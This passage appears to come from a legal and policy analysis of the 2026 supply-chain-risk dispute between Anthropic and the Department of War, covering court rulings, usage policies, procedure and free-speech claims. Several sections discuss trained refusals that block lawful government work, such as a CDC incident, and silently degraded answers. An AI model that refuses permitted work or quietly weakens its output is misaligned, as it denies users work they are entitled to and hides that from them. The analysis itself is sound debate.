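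Both courts have a point. The incident is real evidence that a trained restriction can block lawful government work without anyone intending it, and that the customer may find out only when the model refuses. But the CDC had time to report the fault and wait for a repair. Anthropic also cooperated, so the incident is very weak evidence that it would sabotage a customer.

### What differs in the government version

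According to the March 2026 injunction reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Claude Gov has different safeguards from the commercial model and can, for example, analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Its live monitor cannot block an answer, so a refusal probably comes from the model's training or from the instructions of whoever built the surrounding product.

In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, the commentator Özden (2026) infers, without measurements, that Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than the commercial model but still refuses some, most likely those about mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's two contractual limits may also be present in the model's weights to some degree, and would remain there even if they were deleted from the contract.

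The Department had used Claude Gov for about a year before the designation and could have counted its refusals. Yet the only refusals the district court describes came from the commercial version. If Claude Gov had often refused military work, the government would presumably have given examples instead of relying on a public health agency's trouble with the commercial version.

### A denied function or a product specification

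The reason for a refusal hardly matters to a commander. If a unit relies on a model to read intercepted messages and the model refuses halfway through, the unit loses that function just as it would if an enemy had jammed it, and it may not have time to rephrase the question or switch to another model. Harlow added that the Department cannot anticipate such failures by inspection. He told the judge that an inspector can take a rifle apart and compare it with its specification, but cannot do the same with a model. He also warned that a future model might contain a "corporate moral judgment". Michael had made the political version of this complaint in February. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that he portrayed Claude's constitution as a corporate plot.

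A vendor can reply that buyers often accept built-in limits. Some airliners have computers that override the pilot to prevent a stall, and airlines learn about this feature and train for it. If a provider discloses that its model won't help design nerve agents, and the agency confirms this in acceptance tests, the agency can plan around the limit or buy something else. Judge Lin was also unsure that AI is so different from other products, noting that a drone maker could hide a self-destruct component in any shipment. Harlow answered that models are far larger and more opaque than ordinary software.

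The vendor's argument works well for narrow, stable refusals, such as refusing to help with nerve agents. It works less well for general caution, because nobody can fully specify a tendency that changes with the wording of a request. A provider that relies on this argument ought to publish refusal rates for the kind of work the agency does, as well as a list of forbidden subjects.

The government's argument shows that refusals can be dangerous, but not that they are a supply chain risk. Nobody would call every model error sabotage, even though a confident wrong answer during an operation is at least as dangerous as a refusal.

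### Applying "deny" and "disrupt"

Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. CCIA explains that the D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A trained refusal fits those definitions almost exactly, because the provider arranges the model so that it declines. Good intentions are no defence, since the majority wrote, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

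Judge Henderson, in dissent, would have required intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. The district court similarly read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, not against openly stated positions on contract terms. On either reading, disclosure matters a great deal.

A silently degraded answer is worse than a visible refusal, which denies the user a function but lets them know at once that they need to look elsewhere. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 that moved users suspected of bad intentions to an earlier model. A user who is told of such a switch can allow for it, but an analyst who isn't told may act on a weaker answer, believing it to be the best available. "Disrupt" describes this better than "deny", since the user does get an answer. "Degrade" is the most exact word, but it appears in section 3252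 and not in section 4713.

Both statutes cover what someone "may" do, so an undisclosed guardrail could count as a risk before any request triggers it. In California, the government said it feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model". Deliberate concealment of that kind would probably satisfy even the dissent's reading of section 4713. However, although the Department had begun to audit its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, the district court noted that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

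| Behaviour | Section 4713, majority's reading | Section 4713, dissent's reading | Section 3252, district court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal under a disclosed restriction | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Silently degraded answer | Probably covered | Covered if the provider meant to subvert and deceive | Covered if an adversary did it covertly |
| Guardrail that the provider conceals | Covered | Covered if the provider meant to subvert and deceive | Covered if an adversary did it covertly |
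| Excessive caution that the provider did not know about | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row matters because a provider can disclose only the refusals it knows about. The CDC's trouble seems to belong in that row. Treating every undisclosed refusal as a concealed one would punish providers because training ordinarily has unpredictable results.

On the majority's reading, as on the argument about future versions, Anthropic hardly differs from other leading American providers, because they all train their models to refuse something and so "deny" a function. The real limits on the power, on this reading, are the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures.

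### The "unbiased AI" rules

The government already regulates what providers train into models without labeling them security risks. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and its developers should not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

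The White House's Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must also obtain the provider's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. An agency that needs more detail can ask about training, standing instructions and test results. The order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

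A provider that breaks these terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency terminates the contract, the provider pays for removing the model. The order uses section 4713's verb, "manipulate", for something a provider does in training, but the consequence is an ordinary contract remedy.

The order also supports the distinction between open and hidden restrictions, because it allows a judgment that the user can readily see. But the order is vague, so officials have to decide what counts as an ideological dogma. Its own example is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a provider may reasonably wonder how neutral the test will be.

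Neither principle directly addresses refusals. A model that won't answer a factual question about a disease might violate the truth-seeking principle, but one that won't plan an air strike probably wouldn't violate either. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. An agency worried about refusals could still use the same method. It could set a maximum refusal rate on a sample of its own lawful requests, require the provider to disclose every deliberate restriction, and set a deadline for fixing problems found in testing.

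## Can a provider's usage policy make it a supply chain risk?

So far, the D.C. Circuit has read section 4713 to mean that a usage policy can at least help make a provider a supply chain risk, while Judge Lin has read section 3252 to mean that it can't. This question differs from the one about refusals because a usage policy doesn't change the model. If the Department of War had used Claude for something the contract forbade, Claude might well have complied, and Anthropic could only have complained, ended the licence or sued.

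### How the dispute developed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for some time they accepted Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic had loosened its ordinary policy for them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the version that applied to the Department by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's example of such warfare is a system that selects a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches the strike.

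Both limits were in force in July 2025, when the Department gave Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the same two. From 4 December until 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Michael argued about the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract wording.

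On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. That month Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

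Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses could undermine democratic values and others were beyond what the technology could do safely.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave heavy users such as the Department six months to do so. In a post soon after, Hegseth ordered the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute authorised that ban on outside business.

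Michael wrote his risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determinations under sections 3252 and 4713 on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying that "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Lin blocked the first with a preliminary injunction in March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The final rulings have left Anthropic in much the same position as these interim decisions did.

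### What "any lawful use" changes

A provider that accepts an "any lawful use" term gives up the right to set contractual limits stricter than the law. In practice, the Department's lawyers then decide, at least at first, what the law allows. As Judge Lin summarized the disagreement in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic says Claude is not ready for safe use in the two forbidden areas, while the Department says that it, not a private company, must decide what its tools can safely do.

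Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its reason for the limit on autonomous weapons was technical. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use and that a mistake could be grave. Manufacturers routinely give warnings like this, and the Department could test the claim. The limit might also become unnecessary as models improve.

The limit on surveillance rested partly on a similar worry, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But according to the district court, Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, which amounts to saying that the law permits too much. Anthropic may be right, but officials would understandably object to a supplier using a contract to restrict what Congress has allowed.

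Signing the term would have taken away Anthropic's right to complain about how the Department used Claude, and might have reassured officials that Anthropic would help remove unwanted refusals. It would not have changed Claude itself, which might still have refused some lawful requests.

Less is known about what other providers accepted. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed that layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. The memo leaked to The Information, and the district court describes it. If the layer does include technical limits, OpenAI's model also declines some requests, even if the contract permits them.

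OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a very different position from Amodei on who should judge military operations. He told employees that they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to part of a transcript reviewed by CNBC and quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Even so, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

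The General Services Administration also has standard terms for AI, in the clause that took effect in October. A company that can't accept them, perhaps because of where its model came from, doesn't get the contract. Until March 2026, one could have expected the Department to likewise deny the contract to a supplier that rejected its "any lawful use" term.

### The government's case

Michael's memorandum treats the policy itself as the risk. He wrote that by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. He described the risk as growing in stages, as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed a role in approving operations, then took the dispute to the press, and finally questioned how the military had used Claude.

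The argument works better without any suggestion of sabotage. Thayer (2026) makes it without one in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Department at the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He sees the problem as the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

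Anthropic's two limits are unclear in some cases. If an analyst uses Claude to sort a large batch of intercepted foreign calls and some of the callers turn out to be Americans, it is unclear whether that counts as mass surveillance. It is also unclear whether a missile defence system is autonomous if it fires within seconds while an officer watches and can stop it. If the provider's opinion counts in such cases, a commander has to guess what it will be, and even a well-meaning provider could hesitate when a quick answer is needed.

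This also explains why the Department fought limits on uses it said it did not want. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Department had disclaimed interest in both forbidden uses while insisting that the military needs full access to the technology. If the Department really has no interest in those uses, the two limits would restrict it little at present, but it would still have reason to care who interprets them and who could add a third limit.

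The government's main evidence that the danger was real is that an Anthropic executive questioned a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, this was the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor involved, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The D.C. Circuit described the incident as a dispute over whether the contract barred this use of Claude, which left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

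Michael's memorandum does not quite support that description. He called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms and doubted only whether Anthropic would honour them. The evidence for that doubt is one executive's question, which led to no action. Amodei followed it with an assurance that the company had no objection.

Judge Lin thought Hegseth's other threat undermined the government's case, because it was inconsistent to call the same company both essential and dangerous within a week. The government can fairly reply that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on it, so a company can be both.

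Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain. He had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet agreement on a few sentences would apparently have made it an acceptable partner. Those two positions are consistent only if the threat consisted mostly of the missing contract term.

### Anthropic's case

The Department knew about both limits while it was buying Claude, and Anthropic's answer starts from that fact. The Department could plan around them or buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A usage policy restrains only a customer who has read it, so it can't work as sabotage does, by being hidden from the victim.

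A term is harder to decline when the product comes inside another company's product. The Department can refuse to sign Anthropic's policy, but Larkfield's supplier may have accepted it on behalf of everyone further up the chain, and the Department may never have seen the wording. The government made this argument in California. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the argument, and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

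Anthropic also argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to guard against hostile states and "other bad actors". In its March motion, as quoted by CCIA, Anthropic described itself as an American company committed to national security, with no ties to foreign adversaries. This argument is stronger under section 3252, which requires an adversary, than under section 4713, where "any person" plainly includes Americans. Under section 4713, Anthropic had to rely on the statute's verbs, which describe what a person must do to create the risk.

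### Judge Lin on section 3252

On 27 August Judge Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252. In her view the text concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found support in the Department's 2012 instructions, issued soon after Congress passed the law, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

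She also wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Under the government's reading, she reasoned, the Secretary could exclude any company he found arrogant or hard to trust. The requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security would then mean little, and officials could avoid the protections that contractors normally have.

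Judge Lin said that Anthropic's conduct gave no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage, even if the court deferred to the Department as far as it could. She did not say that an American company can never be an adversary, and on her reasoning, an American provider that planned to poison its model might still qualify as one.

The word "covert" is the easiest part of her reading to challenge, because it is not in the statute. A hostile power could do just as much harm by disabling a weapon openly. But the statute does contain the word "adversary", which on these facts leads to the same result without any rule about secrecy.

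### The D.C. Circuit on section 4713

In a two-to-one D.C. Circuit decision on 25 September, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the verbs in section 4713 require neither a bad motive nor secrecy. Under the dictionary meanings of "manipulate" and "deny" that the majority used, a provider falls within the definition if it skilfully arranges a product so that it will not perform some function.

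The text alone offers some support for this view. "Maliciously" modifies only "introduce" in the phrase about unwanted functions, and Congress would hardly have needed the word if every verb in the list already implied malice. The next item, "extract data", can describe innocent conduct. Congress also wrote "any person" even though an existing defence statute said "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted a wider law.

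Judge Henderson, dissenting, took "otherwise manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often assume that a general word at the end of a list means something similar to the specific words before it. Henderson also relied on the law's history. According to Axios, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at the hearing in May.

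*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) reaches a similar view from the legislative record. It criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. This kind of evidence has limits because a legislature can write a broad law in response to a narrow problem. But it helps when the statute's text alone would cover far more than anyone in Congress seems to have discussed.

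Section 4713 uses "manipulate" twice, once for what the person does to a product's design and once for the effect on the product's function. Read literally, with the majority's definition in both places, the section would cover ordinary engineering, because a supply chain risk would include the risk that someone will skilfully arrange a product's design to control how it works. "Any person" widens the group of people who can create the risk, but it doesn't follow that Congress wanted to include everything those people ordinarily do.

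Judge Henderson wrote that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Officials would not need to predict the provider's conduct, because its published terms would already establish it.

It isn't clear whether the ruling extends to a limit that exists only in a policy or contract. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, on occasions when those restrictions had blocked government users, and on the contract dispute. Only the first two involve doing anything to the product, so a later court could confine the decision to providers that build their restrictions into the model. A court could also apply it to written limits alone, because the statute covers manipulation of a product's "distribution", and a company arranges the distribution of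 its software when it sets the license terms.

In its free speech analysis, the majority described the dispute in a way that favours the wider reading. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". The court said that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential. On that account, Anthropic differed from other providers in its refusal to sign, not in the restrictions it trains into Claude.

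The majority also gave the Department extra deference on national security questions, which helps to explain why it found "ample support" in a thin record. But deference doesn't explain the majority's reading of "manipulate", because judges normally decide for themselves what a statute means.

### Why the majority saw no conflict with Judge Lin

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252. It considered that section's definition narrower, and pointed out that Congress had given the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under the 2018 law, so her decision did not control the outcome.

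Both rulings can be right as a matter of wording. Anthropic is a person whether or not it is an adversary, and a company can openly deny a function without subverting anything. The courts also needed different evidence. Judge Lin found no reason to expect sabotage. The majority looked for a restriction that denies a function, and Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude.

The two decisions are harder to reconcile on why the Department acted. Judge Lin found that it was punishing a critic, while the majority found that it was responding to a refusal to sign.

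If both rulings stand, the word "adversary" in section 3252 will protect few companies. A Secretary who can't show that a supplier is an adversary can instead use section 4713, which covers more products and more people, if he is willing to follow its longer procedure.

### Testing the readings on other suppliers

Larkfield's licence might prohibit clearing an aircraft to fly based on a summary alone. This limit is ordinary and fairly sensible, but it restricts a use that the Department might lawfully choose, so it is stricter than the law in the way Michael objected to.

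Neither Judge Lin nor Judge Henderson would call that limit a supply chain risk. On the majority's reading, the answer may depend on the software. If Larkfield only writes the term, officials would need the argument about distribution. If it also programs the tool to reject any request for a clearance certificate, the definition fits easily, because Larkfield has set up the tool to decline a function. The definition would also cover a program that Larkfield has licensed for 500 users and that blocks the next one. No sensible Secretary would exclude Larkfield over this, but the company's protection would come from the requirement that he find the exclusion necessary to protect national security, not from the definition.

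Suppliers of satellite links and cloud services are a harder case because they can enforce their terms themselves. For example, a satellite company might sell the Navy a communications link on condition that nobody uses it to steer armed drones. If the company then noticed the Navy using the link that way, it could cut the link in the middle of a mission and announce what it had done and why.

The majority's reading easily covers a company that openly cuts off service to enforce its contract, and most people would probably want some law to cover that. The narrower readings are harder to apply because the company has deceived nobody. Judge Henderson would have to treat the cutoff as sabotage, which can be done openly. The lack of secrecy is a problem under Judge Lin's reading too, and officials would also have to show that a company enforcing its contract had become an adversary.

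A cloud company might enforce its terms more gently. If it found that a military unit was storing intercepted calls in breach of those terms, it might give 30 days' notice before closing the account. The unit would lose the service but have time to move its data.

| Invented case | Majority, section 4713 | Dissent, section 4713 | Judge Lin, section 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield forbids a use in its licence only | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
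| Larkfield openly builds the same limit into its tool | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud company closes an account after 30 days' notice | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Satellite company openly cuts a link during a mission | Covered | Covered only if it counts as sabotage | Doubtful |
| Satellite company secretly distorts the signal | Covered | Covered | Covered if the company counts as an adversary |

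The majority's reading covers too many of the cases at the top of the table, and the other two readings may exclude a supplier that openly cuts off access during a mission, which could lead to deaths. Neither motive nor secrecy sorts these cases very well. A better test would be whether the supplier interfered in a way that the buyer had not agreed to. Under that test, a published licence limit would never count as a supply chain risk, and neither would closing an account on agreed notice. A sudden cutoff would count unless the contract allowed it. Neither statute contains this test, though a court could get fairly close to it by reading "manipulate" to cover interference with a product but not the product's ordinary design.

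Anthropic's usage policy belongs near the top of the table. The company could not see how the Department used Claude and could not switch it off, so it had far less power over a mission than the satellite company. The limits it trains into Claude resemble Larkfield's built-in limit, except that nobody can list in advance everything Claude will decline. If officials want to treat Anthropic as a greater danger than Larkfield, that unpredictability is a better reason than the contract.

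CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the ruling does not distinguish transparent licence terms from hostile conduct. Its members sell software with such terms, so it has a stake in this argument. Judge Henderson thought the effect would also reach Anthropic's presumed replacement, which would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A provider negotiating its next contract would know that the Secretary could carry out this threat, even if no Secretary ever did.

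### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic says that the case raises questions of exceptional importance, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

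It argues that the majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the worry as American companies risking punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. "Virtually unchecked" is a slight overstatement, because the Secretary still has to make written findings and a court can review them. But it is accurate about the definition of a supply chain risk, which on the majority's reading would cover nearly all software suppliers.

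The claimed conflict with Judge Lin's ruling is probably the weaker argument, because the majority carefully distinguished that ruling and a federal appeals court does not have to follow a trial court in another part of the country. Anthropic has a better chance of persuading the full court that the reading of "manipulate" is wrong and will affect many other companies.

The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. In the meantime the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

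The California case could go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Anthropic's brief in the D.C. Circuit, an appeal against Judge Lin's preliminary injunction reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Her final ruling in August has made that appeal largely moot, since a preliminary injunction normally lasts only until the court decides the case.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling as well. The deadline is ordinarily 60 days from the entry of judgment, which would have been in late October, but it is unclear whether the government appealed. If it did, the Ninth Circuit may have to decide whether an American company can become an "adversary" by refusing to change its terms.

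## What proof and process must precede an exclusion, and how far may it reach?

Both courts worked from much the same limited evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Michael contained the government's entire rationale. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit also took its account of the Department's reasons largely from that memorandum, yet it found "ample support" for the exclusion. Neither court was reviewing the other, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, so a supplier can win in one and lose in the other on the same facts.

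### How much evidence is enough?

Judge Lin was troubled by both the timing and the small amount of evidence. Secretary Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on Friday 27 February. Michael wrote his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's preliminary report, dated two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation, and Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. Agencies had used Claude for about two years without documenting any supply chain concerns.

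The government replied that officials may prefer an outcome before they study it, and cited a Supreme Court case that allows this. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering its decision.

The memorandum also came from the wrong official, Michael, who runs research and engineering and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The Department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. Congress had removed the requirement for the under secretary's assessment from section 3252 in 2024, but the Department never removed it from its regulations, so Lin held the Department to it. The requirement is sensible because a negotiator, though he may know the company best, is more likely to mistake its stubbornness for danger.

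Lin applied the usual test for agency decisions, which is already lenient. A court sets a decision aside if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She concluded that the government's stated reasons were implausible and probably a pretext.

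The D.C. Circuit needed much less evidence from the memorandum, because the majority read section 4713 to mean that the restrictions Anthropic admits training into Claude can themselves create the risk. Officials have less to prove when "manipulate" covers more conduct, so much of the disagreement over evidence comes from the disagreement over what the word means.

The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the Department. When it refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed the harm to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the danger of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. In September, it held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job.

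There is a good argument for deference. Judges can't easily assess how a model would behave in the middle of a strike, and soldiers may die if a court wrongly keeps a dangerous supplier in place. But deference to expertise makes most sense when an expert has assessed the question. Here the intelligence office did not write the assessment, and the record contained no test results supporting it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs for Anthropic, so people with military experience disagreed, although Congress gave the decision to the current Secretary.

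In the Kaspersky case, the D.C. Circuit did not require proof of a breach either, but Congress had heard public warnings about the company from the heads of several intelligence agencies. A short record might be enough if officials had caught an engineer planting malicious code. Such a record is much weaker support for a prediction about a company's intentions, especially when one official wrote it after his superior had announced the result.

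### Does the supplier get to respond first?

Hegseth used section 4713's exception for urgent national security interests instead of giving Anthropic the usual 30 days to respond. Morse notes that the D.C. Circuit held that he could use the exception.

Anthropic received a short notice on 4 March, after the exclusion had taken effect. The Department supplemented the notice on 19 March, and Anthropic says it first received the determination itself that day. Anthropic asked the Department to reconsider, and the Department refused on 3 June. Anthropic challenged the refusal in a second petition, which the court heard together with the first. The D.C. Circuit rejected both petitions. It held that the Department had "promptly notified" the company and then given it "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion", so in its view a hearing after the exclusion took effect was enough.

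Section 3252 doesn't require notice, but Lin held that the Constitution does. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only if the company also loses a legal right. Lin cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive drinkers" and barred others from selling them alcohol. She reasoned that the designation had similarly harmed Anthropic by labelling it an adversary and taking away its right to compete for contracts.

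The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, citing news reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction had been protecting the company since March.

She then asked whether hearing from Anthropic first would have reduced the risk of a mistake. It almost certainly would have. The main risk cited in the memorandum was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained in a letter why it had no such access. The government later stopped defending that claim. It also could not say that a need for secrecy had kept it from warning Anthropic, because it filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

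Lin relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on its list of "Chinese military companies", so Hesai lost access to some government contracts and financial assistance. The court held that the Department should first have notified Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The government could skip these steps only if it showed a particular need for urgency.

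Five weeks later, the same court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, though the company had not been given a hearing beforehand. The two rulings are compatible only if the Department faced an emergency, which is doubtful. Its chief information officer gave units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with the company on the day the notice arrived. Lin also pointed out that the Department decides when to install a new Claude model, so fear about future models is not an emergency.

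The Department can fairly say that it had to act urgently even if removal would be slow. Every week, more contractors might build Claude into their products, and the country was at war. That would justify an immediate stop on new uses. It is a weaker reason to skip the hearing on everything else, because section 4713 lets an agency delay notice only as far as the emergency requires. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, in its petition for rehearing, argues that the Secretary skipped a step Congress had made mandatory.

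### Can a later hearing repair the mistake?

In California, the government argued that its procedural errors were harmless because there was no doubt about Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action" and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin rejected this argument, writing that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had likewise refused to presume that an earlier reply would have made no difference.

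The June refusal strengthens the Department's argument for section 4713, because by then the Department had heard Anthropic's side and kept the exclusion anyway. But Hegseth had ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final." After that, Anthropic had to persuade him to reverse himself in public, which is much harder than persuading an official who hasn't decided yet.

A supplier may also gain little from winning on procedure alone. The court in *Hesai* found only procedural errors, so it sent the decision back to the Department without cancelling it, and Hesai stayed on the list in the meantime. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation under section 3252 because she found that it was unlawful in substance as well as procedure.

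### Did officials consider milder measures?

Hegseth made the required finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and repeated it in six identical letters to congressional committees. Neither the finding nor the letters name any measure he considered. In a later declaration, Michael said that the Department had considered whether anything less than exclusion and removal would work, but he did not name any alternatives.

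The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Hegseth had recited the required words without doing the analysis. Judge Lin saw an obvious alternative in the Department's ordinary procurement powers, which it could have used to remove Claude from its national security systems. Anthropic had offered to help.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Secretary could make "a clean break". One practical argument for this is that, to choose a milder measure, the Department would have to find out which contractors use Claude, for what, and how much harm a refusal could do in each product. That could take months, and the Department might still miss some uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered that not buying Claude would have spared the company a declaration that damaged its reputation, Bloomberg reported. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, similarly contrasts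 the Department's choice with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

The words "reasonably available" allow some consideration of convenience. An option that takes a year to organise may not be reasonably available in a war. But exclusion is nearly always more convenient than the alternatives. If convenience alone were enough to justify it, the requirement would never prevent an exclusion, and Congress would have had no reason to write it.

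Under Lin's approach, officials only have to name the options they considered and explain why each would fail, which might take two pages. A court can then defer to that explanation, but in this case there was none. On this question, her reading fits the text better than the majority's.

### Was the exclusion a punishment for speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its speech, even if the company is a contractor. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious enough harm to count as retaliation. But it found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

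The court's reasoning, which Reason reproduces at length, rests on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department still gave it a contract and kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay. The Department acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth mocked the company's "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post, but the court thought such rhetoric was rarely a sound basis for judging whether an official had acted lawfully. He also complained at length about the contract in the same post.

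Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and she relied mainly on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the Department, and he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. By contrast, the usage restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk.

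The government's arguments in court also weakened its claim that the contract was the real cause of the designation. The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

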